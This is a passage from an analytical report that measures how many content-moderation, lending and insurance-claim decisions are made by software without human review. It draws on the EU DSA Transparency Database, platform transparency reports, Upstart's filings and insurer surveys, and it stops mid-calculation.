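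Pinterest's filings are more puzzling, and they matter more because there are 169 million of them. They usually report that no software detected the image but that a partially automated process made the decision. That would make sense if a person judged one image to break the rules and software then removed the copies, but it is odd if Pinterest uses software mainly to search for violations. The median item was 372 days old when Pinterest restricted it, which fits a sweep through old copies but also a slow backlog. If copying is the explanation, a large part of Pinterest's filings belongs under "fully automated" as the term is used here.

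Meta's Facebook and Instagram still labeled none of their 237 million statements in the second half of 2025 as fully automated, which conflicts with their own reports. Together with Pinterest, they filed 64% of the eight platforms' statements in that period, up from 42% in 2023. The label on those statements depends on how the two companies, Meta and Pinterest, interpret the word "partially". If Meta alone began labeling its decisions as fully automated, the combined fully automated share for the eight platforms could rise by as much as 38 percentage points in one day without any change in how the work is done.

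The statements also describe decisions of very different importance. More than three-quarters of Meta's statements in 2025 concerned whole accounts, and about 94% of YouTube's concerned advertisements. In 2023, TikTok restricted text more often than video, and much of that text was presumably comments.

### TikTok shrank and the total followed

In late 2023, TikTok filed 52.33% of the eight platforms' statements and labelled 92% of its own as fully automated, which contributed 48.1 percentage points (0.5233 × 0.92) to their combined automated share. In the second half of 2025, it filed 26.9% of statements (169.25 million of 630.27 million) and labelled 91% of its own as fully automated, which contributed 24.4 points.

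That is a fall of 23.7 points. Kitagawa's formula attributes 0.4 of them to the small change in TikTok's labels and 23.3 to the change in its weight:

- labels: 0.396 × (−0.01) = −0.004
- weight: 0.915 × (−0.255) = −0.233

The statements that replaced TikTok's came mostly from Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, which almost never use the fully automated label, so they did little to offset the loss. Including YouTube's 28%, the combined share for the eight platforms was about 50% in 2023. In 2025 it was about 27% if YouTube's share stayed the same. It would have been roughly 24% if YouTube had labelled none of its decisions fully automated, and 33% if it had labelled all of them that way.

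The share of decisions recorded as fully automated on the largest social platforms fell by about 23 points in two years, and almost none of the fall came from a platform handing decisions back to people. With TikTok's weight fixed at its 2023 level, the change in its labels would have lowered the total by about half a point. A halving time makes no sense here because the recorded human share rose, from about 50% to about 73%. Most of that increase consists of "partially automated" statements from Meta and Pinterest.

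In the invented example of the insurers Alder and Birch, the number of fully automated decisions rose while their share fell. On TikTok, the number fell as well. Averaged over the 100 days of the first period and the 184 days of the second, TikTok's filings dropped from 1.85 million a day to 0.92 million, and the fully automated ones from about 1.7 million to 0.84 million. The other seven platforms together went from 1.7 million statements a day to 2.5 million, but TikTok's share of all statements would have fallen even if theirs had not grown.

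It is unclear why TikTok files half as many statements. It may be restricting less content than before, users may be posting less that breaks its rules, or it may not be reporting everything. TikTok submitted no statements on 36 days in the second half of 2025, and its own report for the period lists about 50% more own-initiative actions than the database does. Its median delay between a decision and the statement was 17.6 days, but the delay alone probably matters little, since June decisions reported in July would roughly offset December decisions reported in January.

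Trujillo and colleagues find it strange that Pinterest went from about 0.5 statements per user to about 2. Much of this increase arose because the second period was 1.84 times as long and the user count in the denominator was about a third lower. Pinterest's daily filings rose by 52%, which is substantial but much less than the fourfold increase in statements per user.

The fall in the combined automated share also depends on the starting date. Drolsbach and Pröllochs studied only the first 60 days of the database, when TikTok filed more than 60% of the social platforms' statements, according to *The DSA Transparency Database*. TikTok's share over the full 100 days was 52%. If the total volume was steady, its share must have fallen to about 40% in the last 40 days, partly because it had begun to file late. The fall in the combined automated share would look even steeper if measured from October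 2023, and much gentler if measured from December 2023.

The two audits also leave out the middle of the period. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) counted 1.58 billion statements from eight large social platforms in the eight months around the European election of June 2024, or about 6.5 million a day. That is nearly twice the rate in late 2023 (3.5 million) or in the second half of 2025 (3.4 million). If the extra statements came from TikTok, the combined automated share rose from 50% to well above that in 2024 before falling to 27%. If they came from Facebook and Pinterest, the share may have dropped below 30% in 2024 and stayed there. The Commission's monthly counts by platform and label would show which happened.

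## Do the platforms' own reports and moderator numbers agree with the database?

Online platforms must also publish transparency reports, which give totals for a period instead of one record per decision. These totals often differ from the database's, both for all decisions and for those made by software alone, even though a platform should normally file one statement of reasons for each post it restricts.

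### What the EU template asks for

The platforms' reports varied widely in format and period until 2025, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template, in force since 1 July 2025. Very large platforms now report on each half of the calendar year and publish within two months of its end. The first reports came out in February 2026 and the second in August, so they now cover two half-years on the same template.

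In the template, platforms report how many measures they processed "solely" by automated means and how many they processed without automated means. Any remaining measures must be mixed. The instructions for these fields don't specify how much human involvement stops a measure from being "solely" automated, and the database's label "partially automated" is unclear in the same way.

Platforms use a separate table to report measures they take on their own initiative, without an official order or a formal notice of illegal content. One column is confusing because its heading covers measures taken "after detection with solely automated means", but its instruction covers measures taken "solely using automated means". If software flags 1,000 posts and moderators read them all and remove 900, a platform that follows the heading reports 900 and one that follows the instruction reports none.

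Platforms must also state how accurate their automated removals are and how many moderators they have, including contractors, in full-time equivalents. They must explain any change in how they calculate a figure.

### Conflicting figures from 2023

Meta reported that between 25 April and 30 September 2023 it automatically removed 46.68 million pieces of unpaid content from Facebook and 75.11 million from Instagram. These were 93.94% and 98.44% of the content it removed, but none of its statements in the database carried the label "fully automated".

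X reported 56,000 actions on content and about 2 million on accounts for 28 August to 20 October 2023. It said it took 36.5% of the content actions and 74.3% of the account actions by automated means, which comes to about 73% overall. But in the database it labelled every decision manual.

TikTok's figures differed in the opposite direction. It reported that software made 45% of its removals of non-advertising content in September 2023, while *The DSA Transparency Database* found an automated share of 95% in TikTok's statements for the following weeks. TikTok's report left out comments, which software can remove in bulk, but that can't explain most of the gap. Text made up only 55.5% of TikTok's statements, so even if software had handled all of it, the automated share of everything else would have to be about 89% to produce a total of 95%.

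### The gaps after the template arrived

Trujillo and colleagues compared the first harmonized reports with the database. The table shows how many millions of actions the platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their rules in the second half of 2025, and how far the two sources differ on the automated share.

| Platform | Actions in database | Actions in report | Gap in automated share |
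| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | small |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | larger than Facebook's |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | very large |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 | very large |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 | 29.95 | large |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | small |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | small |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | very large |
| X | none | 20.87 | no comparison possible |

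Pinterest, YouTube and LinkedIn all reported much more automation than they recorded in the database. With samples this big, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so Trujillo and colleagues measured the size of the gaps with Cohen's h. For two shares p₁ and p₂,

h = |2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂|

The result is 0 if the shares are equal and π, about 3.14, if one is 0% and the other 100%. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one. Like the halving time, h gives more weight to a ten-point gap near 100% than to one near 50%. It is 0.34 for 85% against 95% and 0.20 for 50% against 60%.

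For YouTube's advertisements, h is 1.5. Shares of 95% in the report and 31% in the database, for example, would give that value.

### Definitions, missing actions or false labels

Different definitions best explain the gap between Meta's own report and the database. When Trujillo and colleagues counted the database's "partially automated" decisions as automated, the gap for Facebook became small. *The DSA Transparency Database* suggests that Meta may choose "partially" because its staff check how accurate the software is. If those checks come after the removal, or cover only samples, the removals are still fully automated in the sense used here. Meta seems unlikely to be hiding its automation, since it published the 94% figure itself.

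This explanation would change the trend as well as the level. If "partially automated" on Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest means that nobody looked at the case, the eight social platforms' combined automated share was about 91% in both late 2023 and the second half of 2025, and the apparent fall from about 50% to about 27% comes entirely from how these platforms use the word "partially". This assumes that Meta used "partially" for nearly all its statements in 2025, as it had in 2023, and that YouTube's mix of labels stayed the same.

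Definitions may also explain the discrepancies for LinkedIn and YouTube, which may have confused detecting content with deciding what to do about it. In 2023 LinkedIn reported automatic removal 99% of the time. The early audit compared this with 85% in the database and called the discrepancy relatively small. But the 85% appears to be the share of content that software detected. Software made only 21% of the decisions, and in another 64% of cases it detected the content and a person decided. On that reading, the gap in automated decisions was 78 percentage points. YouTube also often combined automated detection with a human decision in 2023. If both companies followed the heading of the template's confusing column, their reports overstate how much software decides.

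That can't explain Pinterest's gap, because its statements usually record that software did not detect the image. Trujillo and colleagues had already counted Pinterest's partially automated decisions as automated, so the remaining gap presumably comes from the detection field. Pinterest has given two incompatible accounts of how it finds images, and we can't tell from either source which is right.

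The reports and the database may also cover different actions. The reports in the table list 794 million actions and the database 625 million. YouTube's statements in the database leave out nearly all the user content it reported removing, and X's leave out all the actions it took on its own initiative. Some omissions have a legal basis, since the Digital Services Act doesn't require a statement of reasons for deceptive bulk advertising, and 95% of X's reported account actions in 2023 concerned spam and manipulation. Snapchat seems to sort its cases differently in each source. Its database entries include 1.76 million actions following formal notices, but its report lists only 2,961.

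Missing actions can't explain the discrepancy for YouTube's advertisements, where the totals differ by less than 2%. They matter more when a platform files only some of its decisions, because changing which ones it files can change its recorded automated share. X, for example, files statements only about illegal content. If it started filing its spam removals too, its recorded automated share could jump without any change in how it moderates.

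The third explanation is that some labels are false, through carelessness or intent. On 5 October 2023 YouTube restricted 732,400 items, compared with a daily median of 112,800. Almost all were advertisements, and YouTube labelled the decisions as not automated. It seems unlikely that people reviewed that many advertisements in a day, although an employee may have banned a few advertisers and used software to disable everything they had posted.

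X's labels are probably unreliable too, but the same-day decisions are weaker evidence of hidden automation than they look. Every decision in the first 100 days is dated the day the content appeared. Even good software finds some content late, so X may have entered the same date in both fields. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams at X prepare the two disclosures, because its transparency report is among the best of the eight and its database filings are the worst.

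If the labels are false, neither source can establish a trend until someone checks a sample of cases against the platforms' internal logs. The direction of change would still be correct if the errors were stable over time, but nobody outside the companies can tell whether they are.

### Why 99% accuracy means so little

The template requires three measures of quality. Accuracy is the share of all items that the software classified correctly. Precision is the share of flagged or removed items that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the software caught.

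| Platform, second half of 2025 | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Accuracy is nearly useless here because most posts are harmless. If 1,000 of 100,000 posts break the rules and the software catches none of them, it is still 99% accurate.

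Facebook's recall of 52% is compatible with a very high automated share. Suppose 1,000 posts break the rules, software removes 520, people remove 33 and the other 447 stay up. Software has made 94% of the removals. The share is high partly because people remove few of the posts that software misses, and because nobody counts the posts that stay up as decisions.

YouTube's recall of 0.15% for user content is hard to believe, and an error or an unusual definition is much more likely. If software made even half of YouTube's 30 million reported removals at the stated precision, that recall would imply more than eight billion rule-breaking items in six months, or about 18 for every YouTube user in the EU.

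A change of definition probably also explains why TikTok's software seems to have become less accurate. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth* put the software's accuracy at 99.1% in the second half of 2024, and TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gave 99.2% for the next six months. Under the new template, the figure was 91.8%.

### TikTok's removals since 2022

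TikTok has published the share of removals made by automation since before the database existed. *Tiktok transparency report moderation 113 million videos* (Sato, 2022) covers the second quarter of 2022. Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report* and Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* give the worldwide counts for late 2025.

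| Quarter, worldwide | Videos removed | Removed by automation | Automated share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April–June 2022 | 113 million | 48 million | 42% |
| July–September 2025 | 204.5 million | 186.6 million | 91.2% |
| October–December 2025 | 175.3 million | 152.6 million | 87.0% |

This is the best evidence so far that a large platform has handed decisions to software. From the first row to the second, the human share fell from about 58% to 9%, a halving time of 1.2 years. If the series ends one quarter later, the halving time is 1.6 years. These estimates treat every removal outside the automated count as human, and they use only three of the fifteen quarters, too few to tell when the change happened.

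TikTok also publishes a "proactive removal rate", which was 99.1% in the last quarter of 2025. It measures how often TikTok removed a video before anyone reported it, so it includes removals by moderators. Meta's quarterly "proactive rate" and YouTube's breakdown of removed videos by who first flagged them also measure detection. They are the closest long-running figures from those companies, but they can't extend TikTok's series of automated removals.

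TikTok's EU reports provide three more figures. Automation removed 80% of rule-breaking videos in the first half of 2024, according to Swipe Insight's *TikTok Publishes Third Transparency Report on EU Content Moderation* (2024). It accounted for 93.8% of removed content in the second half of 2025, according to Social Media Today, and 94.1% in the first half of 2026, according to Drecksler's *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026).

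The 80% and 93.8% figures aren't directly comparable. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* notes that TikTok counted comments for the first time in the later report, and total removals rose from about 27.8 million in the first half of 2025 to 112 million in the second. If the older kinds of content stayed at 27.8 million removals and 80% automation, the total would reach 93.8% with software making about 98% of the comment removals. The higher automation rate would then come entirely from adding comments to the count. The worldwide figures, which cover only videos, suggest that automation of video removals also increased.

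The last two EU readings appear to use the same definition. They imply that the human share fell from 6.2% to 5.9% in six months. At that rate, it would halve in about seven years, or five to ten given the rounding. TikTok's rapid change may therefore be over, but two readings six months apart are weak evidence for that.

### Fewer moderators, counted differently

Euronews (2024) reported that TikTok had 6,287 moderators for the EU in late 2023 and 6,354 in the first half of 2024. The number fell to 5,807 by December 2024 and to 3,674 by the second half of 2025. Drecksler gives 3,738 for the first half of 2026, about 41% below the peak.

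Part of that 41% fall may come from a change in counting. The template requires full-time equivalents, so two people who each work half-time on EU content now count as one. The largest fall, from 5,807 to 3,674, spans the introduction of the template. The number had fallen by 9% before that and rose by 2% afterward. TikTok was also reducing its moderation workforce. In 2025 it moved to cut about 150 jobs in Berlin and several hundred in London, and it linked the British cuts to its growing use of AI.

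The number of moderators is a poor measure of the share of removals decided by people. In the second half of 2025, people at TikTok removed about 6.9 million items in the EU, or roughly 15 per moderator per working day. Moderators presumably spend most of their time on other tasks, such as reviewing posts that they leave up and handling appeals. TikTok could therefore dismiss many moderators and have people review far fewer posts without much effect on the automated share of removals.

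Comparing companies is even harder. Meta's moderators work on both Facebook and Instagram, and some of those who cover Spanish and Portuguese also handle posts from outside the EU. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators with no particular language and didn't explain what they do. X reported a higher number of English-speaking moderators than its total number of moderators.

### Can automation go backwards?

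The automated share of TikTok's removals worldwide fell by about four percentage points in the last quarter of 2025. Total removals dropped by 14%, but the number made without automation rose from 17.9 million to 22.7 million. People may have taken back some of the work, or the mix of rule-breaking videos may have changed. One quarter of data isn't enough to tell which, but the drop shows that the recorded share doesn't always rise.

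Meta changed its policy more openly. In January 2025 it announced that it would focus its automated systems on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. For lesser violations, it would generally wait for a user to report the post. It would also require a higher level of confidence before its software removed anything. Meta conceded that one or two in ten of its recent removals may have been mistakes.

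A change like this can lower the automated share of removals without adding much human review. If software stops removing 1,000 insulting posts and users report 50 of them, moderators review 50 more cases. The other 950 posts stay up without anyone reviewing them, and they don't appear in the EU database.

Meta's EU filings are consistent with some reduction in its moderation of content, but not of accounts. In late 2023 it filed about 375,000 statements a day about posts and other content. In the second half of 2025 it filed fewer than 325,000 a day, while its statements about accounts roughly doubled to at least 960,000 a day. The 2023 figure for content dates from more than a year before Meta announced its policy change, so content restrictions may have begun to fall before the change.

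## How many loans are decided without a person looking?

Lending has no public database like the EU's for content moderation. The longest series on loans made without human involvement comes from one American company, Upstart, and runs from 2017 to 2026. US mortgage records and British surveys of AI in finance cover far more lenders, but the mortgage records show what software recommended, and the surveys count AI systems, not decisions.

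### Where a person can step in

When someone applies online for a $10,000 personal loan, software first checks the applicant's identity by comparing their name, address and other details with credit files. If the details don't match, it may hold the application for an employee to review. The software then calculates a credit score, a step in which people rarely intervene, and applies the lender's policy rules, such as a minimum income. People wrote those rules, but the software can apply them without anyone reading the application.

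A lender's employee is most likely to get involved at the document check. If software can confirm an applicant's income from payroll or bank data, the application moves on without an employee. Otherwise the applicant uploads payslips or takes a phone call, and an employee judges whether the evidence is good enough. For a car or home loan, local rules may also require a person to do something before the lender transfers the money, even if software approved the loan.

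Upstart mostly supplies this process to other lenders, more than 100 banks and credit unions. According to Upstart's 2020 application to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer finance, each partner bank sets its own eligibility requirements and credit policy. Upstart's model then estimates the risks of default and early repayment for each combination of loan amount and duration, and assigns an interest rate and a maximum amount. According to the CFPB, the applicant is approved if that rate falls within the limits of the bank's loan program. Someone can therefore meet all the bank's minimum requirements and still be refused because the model assigns too high a rate.

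So at Upstart, software makes the credit judgment for practically everyone, and employees mainly verify facts. An employee who finds a forged payslip can presumably stop a loan. It is much less clear whether she can approve an applicant the model has refused, as the loan officer in the first section did after noticing the parental leave. If she can't, some of the loans Upstart doesn't count as automated also had no human review of the credit decision.

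Lenders automated credit scoring decades before they automated other parts of the loan decision. Statistical credit scoring spread in the US after Bill Fair and Earl Isaac founded their scoring company in 1956, but for a long time a clerk or loan officer still processed the rest of the application. In 1995, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders, introduced automated underwriting systems. These programs evaluate a mortgage application and report whether the company would be willing to buy the loan.

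### From 29% to 91% at one company

Upstart (2023) dates its pursuit of fully automated loans to 2016 and gives the first four figures in the table, from remarks by its then chief executive, Dave Girouard. The figure for late 2025 comes from PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*, and the last from Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator. The human share is the remaining loans, in which an Upstart employee had some part.

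| Quarter | Automated share of loans | Human share | Halving time since previous row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q2 2017 | 29% | 71% | |
| Q2 2019 | 64% | 36% | 2.0 years |
| Q2 2021 | 69% | 31% | 9.3 years |
| Q2 2023 | 88% | 12% | 1.5 years |
| Q3 2025 | 91% | 9% | 5.4 years |
| Q2 2026 | 91% | 9% | none |

From the first row to the last, the human share halved about every three years on average, but unevenly. It fell quickly until 2019, barely changed for two years, then fell even faster before it stopped falling again.

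A third figure suggests the first pause was real. Upstart's *Form S-1* (2020), the prospectus for its stock market listing, put the share at about 70% in September 2020, the same as the following spring. Figures from Future Nexus, a trade publication, help date the jump after 2021 more closely. It gives 82% for the last quarter of 2022 and 89% for the last quarter of 2023. If the 82% covers the same kinds of loan as the 88% for Q2 2023, the human share fell from 18% to 12% in six months, a halving time of about ten months.

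Those six months were unusual for Upstart because investors had begun to withhold money for its loans in 2022 and rising interest rates put off borrowers. PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Automated Credit Origination Process Draws 'Best Borrowers'* reports that lending through Upstart in 2023 was 59% below the 2022 level. Upstart credits the growth in automation partly to its improvements to the application process, which is probably true. Lenders also tend to keep the safest customers when money is short, and those may be the ones with steady salaries that software can confirm in seconds. That would raise the automated share even if the software stayed the same. Upstart hasn't published the breakdown by type of borrower that would separate the two causes.

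The second pause has lasted longer. The automated share was already 92% in the second quarter of 2025 and was 91% a year later. Because these figures are rounded, the actual fall could be anything from almost nothing to two percentage points. For the same reason, the halving time of 5.4 years in the table could be anywhere between about four and eight years.

The share may have levelled off partly because the easy cases are already automated. People whose income is irregular or whose records contradict each other are hard for software to verify, and Upstart has to keep fraud low while it automates.

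The other reason is that Upstart's mix of loans has changed. It used to offer only unsecured loans, which have no car or house behind them, and now it also offers car loans and home equity lines of credit, which let homeowners borrow against their houses. According to PYMNTS's report on the third quarter of 2025, software alone approved under 1% of the home equity lines in June 2025, 10% in September and 20% in October. By early 2026 Upstart put the figure at just over a quarter. If software alone approved 25% of home equity lines and 92% of all other loans, home equity lines would have to make up only 1.5% of all loans to pull the total down to 91%. The company's overall figure can therefore fall even while automation of home equity lines grows very quickly. Upstart warns that the overall figure may vary with its mix of products.

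Upstart's employees are also involved in more loans than before. Multiplying the human share by the number of loans gives about 30,000 in the second quarter of 2025 (8% of 372,599) and about 50,000 a year later (9% of 558,014). The second number is somewhat too high because the total includes withdrawals from a new credit line, Cash Line, that Upstart leaves out of the automated share. Upstart's costs for verifying borrowers and servicing loans, which are largely staff costs, rose by 34% over the same year, while the number of loans grew by 50%. This suggests that Upstart isn't eliminating the staff who do this work.

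Upstart (2026) reports a record 574,089 loans in its third-quarter 2026 results and describes "more than 90%" of loans as fully automated. Upstart used the same phrase a year earlier, and the figure is too vague to extend the series.

### What the 91% leaves out

Upstart's figure covers loans, so it leaves out applications that were refused or abandoned. This makes a large difference, and one disclosure allows a rough estimate of its size. In the last quarter of 2023, according to Upstart, 92% of automatically approved applications became funded loans, against only 27% of those that involved a manual step. In the same quarter, 89% of its unsecured loans were fully automated. If a is the automated share of the applications, and all three figures cover the same loans, then

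0.92a / (0.92a + 0.27(1 − a)) = 0.89

and a is about 0.70. Of every 100 applications, software alone handled 70, which produced about 65 loans, and employees took part in 30, which produced about 8. People were thus involved in 30% of applications but only 11% of loans.

Upstart presents the gap between 92% and 27% as a benefit of automation, and some of it surely is, since borrowers dislike waiting and uploading documents. But the software also sends the doubtful applications to employees, and many of those would have failed under any procedure. To measure the effect of speed, Upstart would have to process a random sample of straightforward applications manually and see how many borrowers gave up.

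But counting requests that end before anyone asks for documents lowers the share that a person works on. In the second quarter of 2026, only 19.7% of requests for an interest rate ended in a loan. The model refused some of the others, and some people saw their offer and left. If the conversion rates of 2023 still held, the roughly 20 loans per 100 requests came from about 26 applications that software approved or an employee worked on. The other 74 requests ended earlier. Employees worked on about 7 of the 26, which is about 7% of all requests and about a quarter of the applications that got past the first offer. The conversion rates may have changed a lot since 2023, so neither estimate is very reliable.

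The definition also changed. The figures from 2017 to 2023 cover only unsecured loans, from the first request to the transfer of money. The 91% for the third quarter of 2025 includes car loans, which Upstart tracked up to the signing of the loan agreement, according to a footnote on its website. In the 2026 filing, it tracks car loans and home equity lines only up to approval, because some places require human action before funding. Stopping earlier leaves fewer steps where an employee could be involved, so the new definition can only raise the share of car loans counted as automated or leave it unchanged. This is a better way to count decisions, since a notary who witnesses a signature isn't reviewing anything, but it means the last rows of the table aren't exactly comparable with the first four.

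Upstart describes its fully automated loans as having "no human intervention by Upstart", so a loan could qualify even if someone at the partner bank read the file. This seems unlikely to happen often with personal loans, because Upstart advertises approval within seconds, which is too fast for a bank employee to read a file. Car loans are less certain, because many borrowers apply at a dealership, where a salesperson may help with the application but doesn't decide whether the bank will lend.

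The most serious limitation is that all of this evidence concerns one company, Upstart, whose business is selling automation to lenders. A credit union that still interviews its borrowers has no reason to publish a comparable figure, and Upstart's data don't show how many such lenders are left or how fast they are changing.

### A recommendation in every mortgage file

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires most American mortgage lenders to report every application they receive, including those they refuse. Since 2018, the reports have also had fields for the automated underwriting system the lender used and the result it gave, though some small lenders are exempt from these fields. The systems include Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter, Freddie Mac's Loan Product Advisor (called Loan Prospector until 2016) and the programs that government agencies use for the loans they insure or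 guarantee.

In the terms used here, an underwriting system's result is a recommendation, so the first of these fields doesn't measure automation. If Desktop Underwriter returns "Approve/Eligible", Fannie Mae is prepared to buy the loan on certain conditions. The lender still has to meet those conditions, which typically involve documents and the value of the house, and then decide whether to lend. "Refer" also leaves the decision to the lender, which may have an underwriter, an employee who assesses loan applications, work through the file by hand, or may try another system. HMDA has no field for whether a person examined the case afterwards.

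The records do allow a comparison between the software's recommendation and the lender's final action. Suppose software recommends approval for 1,000 applications and a lender refuses 60 of them. An underwriter may have found problems in the documents, or a second program may have applied the lender's own stricter rules. A person may have carefully read all of the other 940 applications, or none of them. Whether the lender followed the recommendation is therefore poor evidence of whether a person reviewed the application.

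Most outsiders cannot make even this comparison. The public HMDA data include the name of the underwriting system but omit its result and the applicant's credit score, to protect borrowers' privacy. Regulators and researchers inside the Federal Reserve can see both.

In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo used the confidential records to test whether lenders treat minority applicants worse than the software does. The software doesn't use race as an input, but it was less likely to give a favourable recommendation to Black and Hispanic applicants, who had lower credit scores and higher debts on average. These observable risks explained most of the difference in refusal rates between minority and white applicants. About one to two percentage points remained, and the researchers think at least part of that reflects risks that lenders could see but HMDA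 doesn't record. The result suggests that human discretion has added little to the racial gap in refusals in recent years, but it doesn't show whether that is because underwriters use their discretion fairly or because they have little left.

*Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (2002), by Gates, Perry and Zorn, compared Freddie Mac's system with manual underwriters. The software predicted defaults more accurately and approved more applicants, especially from groups that had found it hard to get mortgages. All three researchers worked for or with Freddie Mac, which owned the system, so these findings call for some caution.

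*Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, has a stronger design because a US car lender randomly assigned applications to human underwriters or an algorithm. Differences between applicants therefore can't explain the results. The algorithm's loans earned about 10% more profit and defaulted less often. The underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on complicated, risky ones.

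That finding casts doubt on the usual division of labour, in which software decides the easy cases and people decide the hard ones. If it holds elsewhere, lenders have a commercial reason to automate the part that Upstart's employees still handle. But it may not apply directly to Upstart, because the underwriters in the experiment judged risk and set terms, whereas much of the manual work at Upstart is checking whether applicants' documents are genuine. An algorithm that prices risk well may not help with those checks.

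People may also be doing less of the work in mortgage underwriting without the change appearing in HMDA data. Since 2016, Fannie Mae has let lenders use Desktop Underwriter to confirm some borrowers' income, employment and assets from outside data. A lender that adopts this service may stop reading payslips for thousands of applicants, but its HMDA records will show the same system and the same results as before.

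### Only 2% of AI uses in British finance

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervise British financial firms, have surveyed them about their use of AI. Nearly 120 firms responded to the edition published in November 2024, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, and 75% of them already used AI. Firms reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

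A "semi-autonomous" category falls between these, for systems that make a range of decisions alone but are designed to involve people in critical or ambiguous ones. The published summary gives its share as "24% of those", which could mean 24% of all AI uses or 24% of the 55% (about 13% of all uses).

The surveys don't show how the share has changed. The 2019 and 2022 editions were about machine learning, a narrower term than AI, and 106 firms took part in 2019 but only 71 in 2022. In 2019, firms named "human-in-the-loop" arrangements among their most common safeguards. Comparing those answers with the 2% would mix a question about safeguards with one about autonomy.

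The 2% and 91% figures can both describe modern finance because the surveys count uses of AI, and each use has the same weight however many decisions it makes. Suppose a bank has 50 AI uses. Most summarize documents, help programmers or flag suspicious payments, and one decides applications for small loans without human review. Fully autonomous uses are then 2% of the total. But if that one system decides 900,000 of the million loan applications the bank receives in a year, 90% of the bank's loan decisions are automated.

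The survey's categories widen the gap further. Upstart's software decides most applications and passes the uncertain ones to employees, which is close to the survey's description of a semi-autonomous system. A British lender with the same process could report no fully autonomous uses, even though no person reviewed nine out of ten of its loans.

The survey may leave out some automated lending entirely, because a firm may reasonably not think of a traditional scorecard as AI. A scorecard adds up points for income, debts and past repayments, and combined with fixed rules it can approve or refuse a loan with no one involved. Lenders were using scorecards long before anyone surveyed them about machine learning. The 2% figure is useful for supervisors who want to know how far firms trust new AI systems to act alone, but it could understate the share of borrowers who get a decision without human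 review by a factor of ten or more.

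## How many insurance claims are paid or denied without a person?

According to surveys by America's Health Insurance Plans (AHIP), the trade association for American health insurers, software alone processed 37% of health insurance claims in 2002 and 79% in 2011. No independent organization appears to have continued the series. For motor, home and life insurance, the best evidence comes from state regulators, who asked insurers about AI but counted companies and models, not claims.

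### From a bill to a payment

Suppose a man sees a doctor about a painful knee. The clinic sends his insurer a claim that lists the diagnosis and each service as standard codes. The insurer's software checks that the claim is complete, that the man was insured on that day and that the clinic hasn't already sent the same bill. It then checks that his policy covers the services and that they fit the diagnosis, looks up the price agreed with the clinic, subtracts the man's share and pays the rest. If no employee touches the claim from arrival to outcome, health insurers call this **auto-adjudication**. The general term is **straight-through processing**.

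The software can also hold the claim for an employee or deny it, for instance because the policy ended a month earlier. Some claims go back to the clinic because a code is wrong or missing, which makes extra work for the clinic's staff.

Most of these checks are fixed rules, such as "if the policy had ended, deny". A machine-learning model instead learns from past cases, typically to estimate something like how likely a claim is to be fraudulent. Either kind of software can make a fully automated decision. AHIP counted every claim processed without manual work, whatever the software, but the regulators' surveys cover only AI and can miss fixed rules, just as the British surveys can miss lenders' scorecards.

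Motor and home claims usually need more judgment because the insurer has to establish what happened, who was at fault and what the repair should cost. Software may estimate the cost of repairing a dented door from a photograph, while an adjuster, the employee who assesses the damage, still decides what to pay.

### Health claims from 2002 to 2011

| AHIP survey | Claims submitted electronically | Claims processed automatically | Human share |
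| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2002 | 44% | 37% | 63% |
| 2006 | 75% | 68% | 32% |
| 2009 | 82% | 75% | 25% |
| 2011 | 94% | 79% | 21% |

The automated shares for 2002, 2009 and 2011 come from the trade magazine Managed Healthcare Executive, and the 2006 share comes from AuntMinnie's *Electronic claim submission triples* (2006). AuntMinnie explains that "automatically" meant without manual intervention, which is close to this report's definition of a fully automated decision.

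The human share roughly halved between the first two surveys. The second sampled claims from October 2005, so this took three to four years. The human share then fell from 32% to 21% by 2011, a rate that would halve it in nine or ten years. As at Upstart, the automated share rose quickly at first and then more slowly.

The surveys may not have covered the same insurers. The 2006 edition covered nearly 25 million claims that 26 insurers processed in one week, and left out the public programs Medicare and Medicaid (Chin, 2006, *More doctors file electronically, industry says*). The 2011 edition covered more than 453 million claims (Fierce Healthcare, *Electronic claims offer faster receipt, processing*). If the larger sample included a higher share of insurers with good software, part of the later rise came from the change in sample, not from insurers automating more.

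The move away from paper explains some of the early rise. In 2006, insurers could process 71% of electronic claims automatically but only about 44% of paper ones, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Studies Rate Health Claim Processing Efficiency* (2006). In 2002 the rate for electronic claims was 49%. For the overall rate to have been 37% that year, the rate for paper claims must have been about 28%. Kitagawa's formula, with electronic and paper claims in place of organizations, then splits the rise between the two surveys like this:

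- higher rates for each kind of claim: 0.595 × 0.22 + 0.405 × 0.164 = +19.7 points
- more electronic claims: 0.31 × (0.60 − 0.358) = +7.5 points

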